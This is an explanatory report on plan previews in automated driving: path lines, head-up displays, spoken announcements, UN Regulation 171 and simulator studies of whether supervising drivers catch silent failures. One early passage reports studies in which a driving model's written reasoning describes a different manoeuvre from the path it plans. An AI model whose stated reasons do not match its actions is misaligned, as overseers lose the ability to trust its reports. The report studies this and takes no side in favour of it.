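# Predicted-path displays and plan previews in driving and robot systems

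## What a plan preview is, and what its viewer is asked to judge

A plan preview is any display, message or simulation that shows an automated system's planned actions before the system carries them out. Examples include a line on a car's screen marking where the car will steer, a simulated drive that engineers watch before they send commands to a Mars rover, and a translucent robot arm that a headset draws over a worker's view of the real one. Some viewers can stop or change the plan, while others, such as a passenger in a driverless taxi or a pedestrian at the kerb, mostly need to know what the vehicle will do next.

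Suppose a car is driving itself down a two-way street at 50 km/h, and a delivery van is stopped half in its lane. The software plans to ease left over the centre line, pass the van and ease back. The screen shows the planned path as a line curving round the van. The person responsible for the car has a second or two to judge whether the gap is wide enough, whether the software has allowed for the oncoming cyclist, and whether somebody is about to step out from behind the van.

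### From the sensors to the swerve

The car detects its surroundings with sensors. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, uses cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing the return of laser pulses. Tesla relies on cameras. The software uses the sensor readings to build a world model, its internal record of the surroundings and prediction of how they will change. In the street with the van, the world model might hold a stationary object of a certain size, the edges of the lane, a cyclist, and an estimate of where the cyclist will be in three seconds. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one component that combines the sensor data to identify objects and their meanings, and another that predicts what other road users will do and generates possible paths for the car.

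The planner, the part of the software that chooses what to do, then produces a planned path: a route with speeds or times attached, which engineers call a trajectory. *DeepSight* (2026), a research design for a self-driving system, uses a typical format. Its path is a list of points p₁, p₂, … pₙ, where each point pᵢ = (xᵢ, yᵢ) is the car's position at time t + i·Δt, and the step Δt is usually half a second. The software then converts the points into steering and acceleration. The spacing between points shows the car's speed. At 50 km/h they are about 7 metres apart, and if the gap shrinks to 2 metres, the car is slowing to roughly 14 km/h. A plain line drawn through the points doesn't show speed, so the same curve round the van could mean that the car will pass it at a crawl or at full speed.

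The screen also leaves out some of what the world model contains. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of the Model S owner's manual, warns that the picture of the surroundings "may not be a holistic representation" of what the system takes into account. An omission from the world model itself is more dangerous. If the model lacks the person behind the van, the planned path won't account for that person, and any picture made from the model won't show them.

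A correct picture of the surroundings does not guarantee a sensible plan either. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) tested a driving model called Senna on matched scenes with and without a hazard in the road. Senna planned to slow and stop in 12% of cases in both conditions, although its output often described the stopped vehicle. An outline around a van on the screen shows that the software detected it, but the viewer has to check the path itself to judge whether the plan takes the van into account.

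Some newer driving models also write out a reason for their next action. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) presents one from the chip company NVIDIA that produces a written explanation and a planned path, which its developers evaluate over six seconds. According to *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026), a language component writes the reasoning and a later stage generates the path. The path is meant to follow from the reasoning, but the evidence that it does is mixed. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026), researchers altered the camera image of a street with a stopped truck. Alpamayo 1.5's written reason changed from nudging right because of the truck to nudging left because of another vehicle, while the planned path stayed about the same. The experiments in *VLADriveBench*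 (2026) suggest that the reasoning does affect the path. When researchers wrote a car into the model's reasoning on an empty simulated street, the vehicle travelled 20.1 metres less in 5.9 seconds than it did without the insertion.

These results can both be right. Words that a researcher inserts may change the path, even if the model's own words sometimes fail to match it. But for anyone who approves a manoeuvre based on its caption, the mismatches matter more, because the car will follow the path even when the caption describes a different one.

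Any human judgement comes after all this and before the car acts. In a driverless car, the check on most manoeuvres is automatic. Waymo, for example, uses a separate onboard validation layer to verify the paths its main model generates.

### Three purposes that come apart

Designers build plan previews to catch errors, to coordinate with people nearby, and to reassure viewers. The same display of a predicted path can serve all three purposes, so it is easy to mistake evidence that it serves one for evidence that it serves another.

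Catching errors means that a supervisor, the person expected to notice a bad plan and stop or change it, does so. Two numbers measure this. The hit rate is the share of faulty plans that the reviewer rejects, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound plans that the reviewer wrongly rejects. Suppose an experimenter hides 10 faulty plans among 100. A reviewer who rejects 8 of the faulty plans and 9 of the 90 sound ones has a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%. Both figures are necessary, since a reviewer who rejects everything achieves a perfect hit rate and is no use to anybody. (How many faults get through in practice also depends on how rare they are.)

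A preview can help with coordination even if the plan it shows is a poor one. The cyclist coming towards the van needs to know early whether the car will pull out or wait, and can act on that knowledge even if the car should have waited. Researchers can measure success by how soon and how accurately bystanders predict the machine's movement. When the purpose is reassurance, what matters is how people feel about the ride, which researchers usually measure with questionnaires on trust and comfort.

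Studies of in-car displays show that these outcomes can change independently. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) reviews a comparison in which showing the car's own planned path raised trust, while showing the predicted paths of other road users raised mental effort. In another experiment it reviews, graphics overlaid on the real scene showed how the software classified each part of the view. This improved situation awareness, meaning a person's grasp of what is around them, what it means and what will happen next, but did not change trust. To measure how many bad manoeuvres people stop, rather than their trust or awareness, an experiment has to include bad manoeuvres.

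These purposes can conflict. Suppose the van's door is about to open and the software has missed it. The line on the screen is smooth and shows no sign of uncertainty, so the passenger relaxes. A light on the car's front shows the cyclist that the car is pulling out, and the cyclist gives way. The preview has reassured the passenger and coordinated with the cyclist, but it hasn't exposed the fault, and the car is still heading for the door. A display that exposed such faults well might well lower trust, at least for a while, and would then be rated a failure on a trust questionnaire.

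### What the viewer can still change

Who counts as the supervisor depends on the car's level of automation. The engineering standards body SAE International sorts driving automation into numbered levels, and the boundary that matters here is between Levels 2 and 3. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) reserves the term automated driving system for Levels 3 to 5, at which the hardware and software perform the complete driving task. SAE calls Levels 1 and 2 driver support. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a Level 2 system, as TechSpot reported in August 2026, so the person at the wheel is responsible throughout, even while the software steers and brakes. Waymo's taxis operate at Level 4, within mapped areas and with no human driver, so a passenger who dislikes the line round the van is not the supervisor. If anyone weighs in on the plan,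 it is likely to be a remote assistant, who gives the vehicle information or advice from elsewhere without steering it.

Time also limits what a viewer can judge. At 50 km/h a car covers about 28 metres in two seconds and 83 metres in six. In those few seconds, a supervising driver has to look at the screen, compare it with the street, decide whether to intervene, and brake or steer if necessary. Engineers planning a Mars rover's drive can spend hours on it because the rover stays where it is until the commands arrive.

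Systems also differ in what happens if the viewer does nothing. Aviation researchers call it management by consent when the machine may not act until a person agrees, and management by exception when it goes ahead unless a person stops it. Tesla's cars have used both. Tesla's *Navigate on Autopilot* describes a panel that shades the lane the car proposes to enter. The car stays in its current lane until the driver confirms with the turn signal or a stalk, and a chime sounds if three seconds pass without an answer. In Tesla's *Navigate on Autosteer*, confirmation is still the default, but the driver can switch it off. Full Self-Driving (Supervised) doesn't require confirmation, so the car changes lane even if the driver is inattentive. According to Tesla's manual, a driver who objects to a lane change has to cancel the turn signal or take the wheel.

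That looks like a strong argument for management by consent. The 206 airline pilots surveyed in *Automation management strategies pilot preferences and operational experiences* strongly preferred it, most often giving control as their reason. Their preference shifted towards management by exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was less critical. The survey also found that 78.2% of them had been surprised by automation at some point.

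But people asked to consent to a machine's plan don't always check it properly. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. In every descent, either the instruction contained incompatible goals or the automation carried it out inappropriately. The pilots often failed to notice these conflicts and let the automation proceed, especially under time pressure. They were particularly poor at catching faults in how the automation carried out an instruction, and missed these most often when it did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attributed the difficulty to poor feedback from the system and the pilots' trouble predicting what it would do next. A plan preview can supply some of the missing feedback, but it helps less with forming expectations, because a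 driver who doesn't know how a car should pass a van has nothing to compare the displayed path with.

The last difference is whether the viewer can see the scene directly. The driver behind the van can see a pair of feet below the van's far side through the windscreen. A remote assistant sees only what the car's cameras send, and a rover team sees only what the rover photographed. The less a viewer can see independently of the machine, the more the review consists of checking the machine's plan against its own data.

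### How a reviewer goes wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's suggestions and warnings instead of checking for oneself. Psychologists distinguish errors of commission from errors of omission. A driver makes an error of commission by accepting a displayed path around a van even though the path plainly passes too close to a cyclist. If the display does not show the cyclist and no warning sounds, a driver who never looks for one makes an error of omission.

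Complacency, a related problem, means checking the machine too little because it usually works. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, found that it arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. When people must approve plans, complacency can lead to routine approval, often called rubber-stamping, in which they accept plans without a check that could have led them to refuse. Routine and careful approvals look the same to an observer because both are a button press.

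These habits do the most harm when there is a silent failure, an error that the system does not detect and so cannot warn about. When the software's estimates about the van are uncertain, the car can slow down or sound a chime. But if the software misclassifies the opening door as part of a wall, the preview looks the same as it does when the system is working correctly.

### Highways in the sea and the sky

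Early path displays helped people steer by hand. In 1961 the US Navy submarine USS Shark received a display that showed the helmsman a path to follow, drawn as "a synthetic highway in the sea", according to TWZ's *Check Out This Vintage Mystery Navigation Screen*. A related device, the predictor display, shows where a vehicle will be some seconds from now. Sperry Gyroscope Company's *Research in Predictive Instrumentation for Manual Control* (1963) described several versions for aircraft. The simplest drew the paths the aircraft would take if the pilot held the stick still, centred it, or pushed it hard to either side. Another drew the path that would result if the pilot followed every command of the flight director, a computer that works out the correct control movement. The most elaborate version came close to having the pilot review a machine's plan, because the pilot could alter the director's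 program if the predicted path looked inadequate and watch the prediction change.

Engineers at the Sperry Gyroscope Company also considered how far ahead a prediction should reach. If a vehicle takes two seconds to respond, a one-second prediction is useless because nobody can act on it in time. A prediction that runs past the end of the manoeuvre has no practical value either. For the car and the van, the lower limit is the vehicle's response time plus the driver's reaction time.

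Tests in the following decades were encouraging. *Advanced Integrated Aircraft Displays and Augmented Flight Control* (Roscoe, Eisele and Bergman, 1975) describes a 1964 helicopter simulator study that compared ordinary instruments with a pictorial display of the ground and the commanded path. Pilots flew about equally well with either until they also had to read digits aloud. Their performance then got worse with the ordinary instruments but stayed fairly steady with the pictorial display.

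For remote control, the gains could be larger. Verplank's *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles*, a paper from the late 1970s, describes a simulated submersible that sent back one still picture every eight seconds. Without a predictor, operators had to creep along to follow the course, and took about five minutes and 40 pictures to complete half of it. With a symbol on the old picture showing where the vehicle should be by now, they completed the whole course in three minutes and 23 pictures. Verplank called the results preliminary. The simulation had no currents, so the vehicle's motion always matched the predictor's model.

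Aviation displays later combined the highway with the predictor. *Predictor Symbology in Computer-Generated Pictorial Displays* describes a display that Grunwald developed for airliners in the early 1980s. It shows the approach path as a square tunnel 300 feet wide, with an aircraft symbol ahead at the predicted position. *Evaluation of a computer-generated perspective tunnel display for flight path following* describes an earlier helicopter version, which beat two other displays in every simulator experiment, including one in which pilots had to detect and correct failures in automatic flight. The best prediction time for following the path was 4 to 7 seconds.

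Of all this early work, the failure-detection result is the most relevant to catching errors, but it depended on a feature that most car displays lack. The tunnel showed where the helicopter should go and the symbol showed where it was going, so a fault appeared as a gap between them. On current Teslas, a blue line represents the driving path, according to the company's support page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*. The system chooses that path and the display has no tunnel to compare it with, so the driver has to judge where the car should go by looking at the street.

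## Planned-path displays for drivers who supervise automation

How easily a supervising driver can compare a path line with the street depends partly on where the line appears. A dashboard screen shows the line on a small drawing of the road, so the driver has to look down, match the drawing to the scene outside, and look up again. A head-up display projects graphics onto the windscreen, and an augmented-reality version places them so that the line seems to lie on the road itself. The driver then doesn't have to match a drawing to the road, but the line is much harder to draw accurately.

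### From a list of points to a line on the road

The designer first has to choose a time horizon, the number of seconds of the planned path to show. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) used a display of the next three to five seconds in a simulator experiment on silent failures. An earlier display in Toyota's simulator marked the car's position one, two and three seconds ahead.

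A line showing the next three seconds of travel gives the driver little warning. At 50 km/h it covers 42 metres of road. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 35 metres to stop. When the far end of the line first reaches the stopped van, the driver therefore has only half a second to notice the problem. At 100 km/h the line covers 83 metres and stopping takes 97, so braking alone can't prevent the crash. A longer line would give more warning, but its far end depends on predictions of what other road users will do, and the software is more likely to revise it.

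The system then projects the path onto a display. A dashboard screen can show the path from a fixed virtual camera, but a windscreen display has to draw it from the position of the driver's eyes. If the eyes are h metres above a flat road, a point x metres ahead and y metres to the side appears arctan(y/x) to the side of straight ahead and arctan(h/x) below the horizon. With eyes at 1.2 metres, a point 10 metres ahead appears 6.8 degrees below the horizon, and a point 42 metres ahead only 1.6 degrees below it. The farther half of a 42-metre line, which gives the driver the most warning, therefore spans about 1.6 degrees vertically, less than the width of a thumb at arm's length.

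The projected image is also narrow. *A Review of Automotive AR-HUD Interfaces* (Vezzani, Strada and Bottino, 2026) reports that the field of view of most current systems rarely exceeds 20 degrees. At a distance of 10 metres, a 20-degree image spans about 3.5 metres, roughly the width of one lane, so in a tight turn at a junction the path soon runs off the edge.

Registration is the alignment of graphics with the real scene. To achieve it, the system has to track the driver's eyes, estimate the car's own position, model the surroundings and correct for the curve of the windscreen. An error of one degree shifts the displayed path sideways by about half a metre at a distance of 30 metres. If the planned gap between the car and a van at that distance is one metre, the driver may see a gap of half a metre or one and a half metres. Delay adds to the error when the car turns, so the displayed path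 is least accurate during a swerve, when the driver most needs it. If the car is turning at 10 degrees per second and the picture is a tenth of a second late, the path is out by another degree.

Planners recalculate the path many times a second, and most revisions are too small to notice. But the software may rate two plans almost equally, such as passing a van now and waiting behind it. A slight change in a cyclist's estimated speed can then change which plan it selects, and the displayed line jumps from a curve around the van to a stop behind it. Designers can smooth out these jumps, but the display then briefly shows a path that the car will no longer follow.

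These problems mostly don't arise with laboratory displays. In Wang and colleagues' study, experimenters drove the simulated routes by hand, then played back the recordings with graphics on top, so no planner was revising the path while participants watched. Such conditions are typical of the field. Among the studies in Vezzani and colleagues' review that used a single kind of test, 65 used virtual simulation, 19 used methods such as pictures and questionnaires, and 8 took place on the road. Displays in real cars may well perform worse than the results below suggest.

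### What cars on sale show

Tesla's blue line appears on a screen, but some other manufacturers put graphics on the windscreen. Vezzani and colleagues write that displays in the Volkswagen ID.3 and ID.4 can highlight the lane and the vehicle ahead, and that the display in the Mercedes S-Class can show chevrons for an upcoming turn.

The reviewers class these as wayfinding graphics. A chevron pointing left shows where the navigation route goes, which would be just as useful to somebody driving by hand, but it doesn't show a supervisor how closely the software will pass a van on the way to the turn. It is also unclear how well the graphics line up with the road. According to Vezzani and colleagues, Volkswagen's public material doesn't explicitly mention real-time registration, and Mercedes alludes to anchored graphics without giving technical details.

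In October 2025, the U.S. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving after reports that cars had run red lights or entered the wrong lane. The agency set out to examine what warning drivers received of the system's next move, how long they had to respond, and whether the system detected traffic signals and displayed them correctly. Even an accurate display can leave drivers too little time to respond if the planned path appears only as the car begins to move.

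### Recognising a bad path in a photograph

An online experiment with 394 drivers in Australia tested the most basic question, whether people can read a path line at all. The drivers looked at photographs of traffic scenes with a "shared intended pathway" drawn on the road, coloured green for accelerating, yellow for cruising and red for braking. In some versions of a scene the path was safe, and in others it led towards a collision that the car had failed to predict. After worked examples and two practice trials, each driver viewed six photographs and answered yes or no to whether a human needed to intervene.

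They chose correctly 87% of the time. (The 3,151 answers come to about eight per person, so they probably include the practice trials.) Participants rated their trust in the car at an average of 5.5 on a seven-point scale when the displayed manoeuvre was safe and 2.2 when it was unsafe.

This is good evidence that ordinary drivers can understand such a line with very little training, but much weaker evidence that they would catch a fault on the road. Two of the four versions of each scene showed an unsafe path, so faults were common and guessing would have been right about half the time. The instructions explained what a fault looked like, and anyone who answered wrongly had to try again. On a real road, a driver may watch thousands of safe paths before an unsafe one, and attention fades over such long stretches.

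The photographs also stayed on the screen until the participant answered. The experiment timed the responses, but participants faced no imminent collision. They took an average of 4.75 seconds to respond to the unsafe scenes, including the time to move the cursor and click. A car at 50 km/h travels 66 metres in that time. Participants also made more mistakes on unsafe scenes than on safe ones, so the hit rate was probably below 87%. Every photograph included the path, so the experiment can't show how much more people noticed with it than they would have from the scene alone.

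### Catching the fault in a moving simulator

Simulator studies put drivers back under time pressure. The most encouraging result comes from an experiment in Toyota's simulator with 48 of the company's employees, published in 2019. They travelled along an urban expressway for about 20 minutes with their hands off the wheel, and were told to watch the traffic and take over if necessary. Half had a head-up display that continuously marked the car's future position with three pointers, while the others saw an arrow only when the planned path changed. During the drive, the car overtook slower vehicles and steered round an object in the road. Near the end, it failed to detect another object and kept driving straight towards it.

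Of the 21 drivers with continuous pointers and usable data, 19 avoided the collision, compared with 13 of 23 in the other group. The pointers also led drivers to act earlier. Drivers with pointers put their hands on the wheel 4.0 seconds before the predicted collision and overrode the steering 3.1 seconds before it, compared with 2.2 and 2.0 seconds in the other group.

The likely reason is that the pointers kept showing the car going straight when it should have been going around an object. Participants had already seen the pointers shift sideways for an object that the car did detect, so they knew what a good plan looked like. An arrow that appears only for changes can't give that cue, because a car that has missed an object plans no change. But the comparison doesn't show how either group would have done without a path display, and each driver experienced only one failure, less than half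 an hour after first using the system.

*Walking the Line* describes an experiment at Kennesaw State University in which participants monitored a simulated automated car with or without its planned route projected onto the road ahead. The car could head for a crash without asking them to take over. According to Wang and colleagues, the published version of the study, by Jung, Labriola and Baek (2023), found that projecting the path improved drivers' takeover responses.

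*Augmented Reality Head-Up Display* (Feierle, Schlichtherle and Bengler, 2022) compared an augmented-reality display with a baseline display in city driving, where the supervisor has more to look at. At the Technical University of Munich, 52 people, split between the two displays, took a partly automated urban drive with two malfunctions, one in speed control and one in steering. The augmented-reality group took over significantly sooner and crashed less. But many drivers crashed with either display, and the researchers concluded that partly automated cars in cities need a fallback besides the driver. Among drivers who avoided a crash, those with augmented reality handled the car no better after taking over. The experiment compared two whole displays, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from any single graphic.

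Wang and colleagues' results are less favourable to the path line. Their 48 drivers each met six silent failures, including a pedestrian crossing against a red light and another emerging from behind a parked vehicle. In four equal groups, the drivers saw no added graphics, the planned path, labelled boxes around the objects the car had detected, or both the path and the boxes. Drivers took over in 186 of the 218 events in the analysis. The type of display had no significant direct effect on whether they did, while daylight and a clearly visible hazard each made a large difference.

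With only 12 drivers per display, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers calculated a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Their statistical model also suggested that the displays helped indirectly, since they improved situation awareness and drivers with better awareness were more likely to take over. For the path line alone, though, the estimated indirect effect was 0.33 on the model's scale and the estimated direct effect was −0.34, so the two nearly cancel out. The direct estimate is too imprecise to show that the line does harm, but the experiment provides little evidence that the line alone helped. Drivers also rated their awareness after each event, when they already knew whether they had caught the failure, which may have influenced their ratings.

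The share of drivers who intervened is a poor basis for ranking these displays, because the experiments set very different tasks. Drivers in Toyota's experiment met one undetected object after a long spell of correct driving. Drivers in Wang and colleagues' experiment practised on a silent failure and then met six more. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a simulator study of supervision, the car headed for a motorcycle in every automated trial, and the instructions warned participants that it might falsely detect objects and cause collisions. People who expect a failure watch for it, so high intervention rates in such tests are weak evidence of how often drivers would intervene on an ordinary commute.

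### Boxes around recognised objects

In principle, boxes around detected objects complement a path line, since a pedestrian without a box is an early sign that the planned path won't account for them.

The Australian experiment found no significant effect of boxes on accuracy, response speed or trust. But each scene had the same boxes whether the path was safe or unsafe, so only the path could reveal the fault. A fair test would omit the box around the road user that the car had failed to detect.

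Wang and colleagues tested graphics that put boxes around the hazards a simulated car had detected and drew its planned path as a line. When the car failed to detect a hazard, the box was missing, the path ran into the hazard, or both. Drivers who saw only boxes reported higher situation awareness than drivers with no graphics, by 0.6 points on a questionnaire where the average was 5.2. Adding the path line to the boxes lowered reported awareness, perhaps because the combined display was cluttered. This counts against showing supervising drivers everything, even though only the combined display lets them check the path directly against what the car has detected.

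A box may also be a poor way to mark a person, because it can cover part of the person and does not show where they are going. Vezzani and colleagues describe an experiment in which drivers correctly interpreted pedestrians' movements almost three times as often with a virtual shadow, stretching from the pedestrian's feet in the direction of travel, as with a box.

More fundamentally, to detect a fault the driver has to notice that a graphic is missing during the second or two when it should appear. The driver can do this only by looking at the object itself, and a driver who is already looking at an unmarked pedestrian in the car's path hardly needs the display.

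### Looking, believing and having time

An early Munich experiment recorded where drivers looked when a graphic was missing. In *Erprobung einer kontaktanalogen Anzeige für Fahrerassistenzsysteme beim hochautomatisierten Fahren*, Weißgerber, Damböck and colleagues had 24 people supervise two 25-minute motorway drives, one with a windscreen display and one without. The display drew the car's course in its lane, bracketed the vehicle ahead and framed each speed-limit sign that the system recognised. The route included 40 changes of speed limit, and the system missed two. The researchers analysed one of these, where the limit fell from 120 to 100 km/h but no frame appeared and the car didn't slow down. They kept the traffic ahead from slowing too, so that its brake lights wouldn't reveal the fault.

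Eleven of the 24 drivers intervened with the display and ten without it. The eye-tracking data suggest that the totals were close because the display helped some drivers but made others less attentive. Eight of the 13 drivers who failed to intervene with the display never looked at the sign, compared with 3 of the 14 who failed to intervene without it. The researchers suggest that the display had raised some drivers' trust in the system, so they checked less. Yet the six drivers who intervened on both drives did so significantly earlier with the display, apparently because they noticed the missing frame before they reached the sign.

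One response is to have the driver approve planned manoeuvres. *Task-Based AR-HUD in Autonomous Driving* describes a simulator study of a windscreen display that does this. The display made drivers feel more engaged and drew their attention back to the road, compared with two displays that only showed information. But the researchers analysed ratings of perceived control, comfort, compliance and emotional experience, which can't show whether drivers would refuse a dangerous manoeuvre. Airline pilots studied by Olson and Sarter also had to consent to plans, and they often consented to faulty ones.

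Drivers may also see a fault and not act on it. In the Munich experiment, 5 drivers with the display and 11 without it looked at the missed sign and still let the car continue. They may not have taken in what they saw, or may have decided that 120 km/h was fine. A driver who sees a path line pass too close to the van may also hesitate because they expect the software to redraw it in a moment, as it usually does.

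A path line may even encourage that hesitation. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, it raised trust by about 16 points compared with no graphics, and the path and boxes together raised it by 21, on a scale where the average rating was 46. Drivers gave these ratings after events in which the car had failed to deal with a hazard. An unsafe path sharply reduced trust in the Australian study, but participants there were comparing bad paths with good ones, while Wang and colleagues compared having a line with having none. Showing a line can therefore raise trust overall, even if people trust the car less when the line looks wrong.

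Finally, the driver needs enough time to avoid the hazard. Wang and colleagues counted a takeover as successful if the driver turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake more than a tenth of the way before the collision. The simulator then skipped the rest of the event as if the car had avoided the hazard. The average lead time was 1.1 seconds, or 15 metres at 50 km/h. Hard braking from that speed takes 14 metres, so some of the "successful" drivers would probably have hit something. Toyota and Feierle's team counted actual collisions, so their results are the better guide to safety.

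Graphics can help with the choice of response as well as its timing. In another simulator experiment, where the car did ask the driver to take over, overlays showing a carpet on the road or an arrow didn't significantly speed up the first reaction, but they helped drivers choose correctly between braking and changing lane. In a silent failure, the driver gets no such prompt to start choosing.

How early a driver can take over depends mostly on the scene. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, drivers took over about a second earlier when the hazard was visible from the start than when it was hidden at first, and about 0.6 seconds later at night than by day. Both differences are large compared with the average lead of 1.1 seconds. A path drawn past a parked van looks safe until someone steps out from behind the van, and by then the driver can see the person directly.

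## Announcing and explaining a manoeuvre before the car makes it

A line curving round a parked van shows where the car will go but not why. A short message can add the reason. A "what" message states the action, such as "Moving left", and a "why" message states the cause, such as "Van blocking the lane". A message can also combine the two, as in "Moving left to pass the van".

When a "what" message announces a move left, a supervising driver can judge whether there is room. A "why" message reveals part of the software's world model, which the driver can check against the road. If the message mentions a van and the lane is empty, the driver learns that the software has detected something that isn't there.

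A message before the manoeuvre gives the driver a chance to stop it, while a later one can only explain a surprise. The later message may still help the driver predict what the car will do next time.

Announcements can reveal a manoeuvre that the car shouldn't make, but they don't help when the car fails to detect a hazard, because the software then plans no manoeuvre to announce. The arrow in Toyota's simulator had the same weakness.

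### One lane change under UN Regulation 171

UN Regulation 171 sets out the information a car must give its driver before it starts a manoeuvre by itself. The regulation applies in the European Union and other places that have adopted it, and covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. The version in force in 2026, the 01 series of amendments, became binding on 26 September 2025, according to a United Nations notice (2025).

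Under the text in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025), a driving system may start a lane change without asking the driver only on a motorway and in a mode that requires the driver's hands on the wheel. The manoeuvre must have a justifiable reason, such as following the flow of traffic, and the target lane must be clear. The system must also have detected the driver looking in a direction that suits the manoeuvre, and it must not have warned the driver to watch the road in the previous seven seconds.

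The system then has to announce the lane change visually, and the turn signal doesn't count. It must also give a sound or vibration when the procedure starts, unless it has established that the driver saw the visual message.

The message should come early enough for the driver to understand the manoeuvre and the traffic, and the driver must have time to reject the plan before the car carries it out. The notice can be shorter if a collision is imminent. The regulation sets no specific number of seconds, but its first version, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), called for at least three seconds' notice "where possible".

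The turn signal must still normally flash for at least three seconds before the lane change manoeuvre starts, to warn other road users. The regulation defines that start as the moment a front tyre crosses the lane marking, so the car may already be drifting towards the marking during those three seconds. At 110 km/h it covers 92 metres in that time. If the lane change is delayed, the system can keep waiting, but it may exceed seven seconds, or 214 metres at the same speed, only where national traffic rules allow.

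If the driver's message appears with the turn signal, the driver may have only those three seconds. Reading the message and checking the mirror could easily take two of them.

The mirror check matters because the driver may see a car that the system can't. The regulation limits how hard a lane change may force a vehicle behind to brake. If the vehicle behind is faster by Δv, and the overtaking car's speed is v, the required gap is roughly

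Δv · t + Δv² / (2 · 3 m/s²) + v · 1 s

where t is the delay before the other driver brakes, which can be as short as 0.4 seconds if the system has already had the vehicle in view for a second. For a car approaching at 130 km/h, the gap comes to about 38 metres. At 200 km/h, which is legal on parts of the German motorway network, it is about 145 metres.

If the sensors detect nothing behind, however, the system assumes that a vehicle just beyond their range is travelling at no more than 130 km/h. Sensors that reach 80 metres back would satisfy the calculation even if a car were approaching at 200 km/h from 100 metres away. That car's driver would have to brake at more than 5 metres per second squared to keep the required distance. A display based on these sensors could not show the approaching car, but the supervising driver might see its headlights in the mirror.

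The driver can reject the lane change or take over. The system must not attempt the same manoeuvre again unless circumstances change or a collision is imminent. The driver can also end a manoeuvre in progress by steering against it. If the system abandons the lane change, it must inform the driver with a visual signal and a sound or vibration.

At least once a year, manufacturers must report how many system-initiated manoeuvres were aborted. The reporting table doesn't separate drivers' rejections from the system's own cancellations, so readers can't tell from the figures how often drivers catch a bad plan.

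### What the regulation leaves open

The regulation requires a reason for the manoeuvre but doesn't require the car to display it. The message "Changing lane" could meet the requirement even if the driver doesn't know why the car is changing lanes.

For detecting inattention, the regulation treats the dashboard and instrument panel as irrelevant to the driving task, so a driver who reads an announcement there counts as looking away from the road. A brief glance won't trigger a warning, but long explanations are a poor fit for a display the driver should barely look at.

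The current rules would also stop the car from pulling out round the van unless the driver commanded or confirmed it, because crossing the centre line counts as a manoeuvre and a city street isn't a motorway. That may soon change, because regulators adopted a 02 series of amendments in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*. If the new series takes effect six months after the UN notifies governments, as the previous one did, it will do so in December 2026 at the earliest.

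According to the European Transport Safety Council's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), the new rules allow the system to initiate manoeuvres with the driver's hands off the wheel on motorways and with hands on the wheel on all roads, including city streets. The council objects that a camera can show where drivers are looking but not whether they are thinking about the road.

At a UN working party meeting in January 2026, China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA*. The head of the drafting group replied that each new series added uses and was not meant to fix safety deficiencies, and the meeting's chair said safety data from any delegation would be welcome. Norway's representative worried that the new permissions brought driver assistance too close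 to full automation.

The issue is pressing for Tesla because its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) changes lane without the driver's confirmation. According to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), EU member states may vote as early as 15 December on approving the system under the name Tesla Assisted Driving.

### What drivers do with a reason

The best-known experiment on message content suggests that leaving out the reason can be a mistake. In *Why Did My Car Just Do That?*, Koo, Kwac, Ju and colleagues (2015) put 64 people in a driving simulator at Stanford University. Before the simulated car braked automatically, some drivers heard what it was about to do ("The car is braking"), some heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), some heard both, and some heard nothing.

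Drivers who heard only the action drove poorly. Those who heard only the reason drove better and liked their message more. Those who heard both drove most safely but had more negative feelings. The reason may have helped more than the action because "Obstacle ahead" directs attention to the road, while "The car is braking" tells drivers something they are about to feel anyway.

That result doesn't show that a "what" message is harmful before a lane change. A driver can't feel a lane change coming, so the announcement adds more information than it does with braking, and the mirrors are an obvious place to check. The experiment measured driving performance and attitudes, not whether drivers noticed that the car was braking for no good reason. A regulator could still reasonably take the result as a warning against assuming that any announcement is better than none.

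Longer explanations can also require more effort. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou, 2022) tested explanations online with 340 people. The explanations covered what the car had perceived, what that meant, or what would happen next. Participants reported the highest trust when the explanation covered meaning, but also a higher mental workload. They were watching videos, where extra workload matters little, but it could take up part of the three seconds a supervising driver has before a lane change.

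### Before the act or after it

*Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) compared explanations given at different times. Each of the 32 participants rode in a simulated automated car under four conditions: no explanation, an explanation before the car acted, an explanation afterwards, and an explanation followed by a chance to approve or refuse the action. Explanations before the action were associated with higher trust and a stronger preference for the car. Anxiety and mental workload didn't differ.

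This evidence supports announcing manoeuvres early to make people more comfortable with automation. It gives much weaker support for using the announcements as a safety check, because none of those measures shows whether people would refuse a bad plan if given the chance.

Passengers may also tire of a car that explains everything in advance. In *What and When to Explain?*, Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023) used mixed reality to add graphics to the view of passengers riding in real vehicles. Some graphics appeared constantly and others only when the traffic looked risky. Showing what the car had perceived improved ratings of trust, safety and situation awareness without adding mental effort, even though these graphics gave no reason for the car's behaviour. The researchers concluded that estimated traffic risk could determine when to show an explanation, particularly for passengers who feel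 overwhelmed.

That approach is less suitable for a supervisor, because if the software fails to recognise a danger, its risk estimate stays low and no explanation appears.

### Visualisations for passengers

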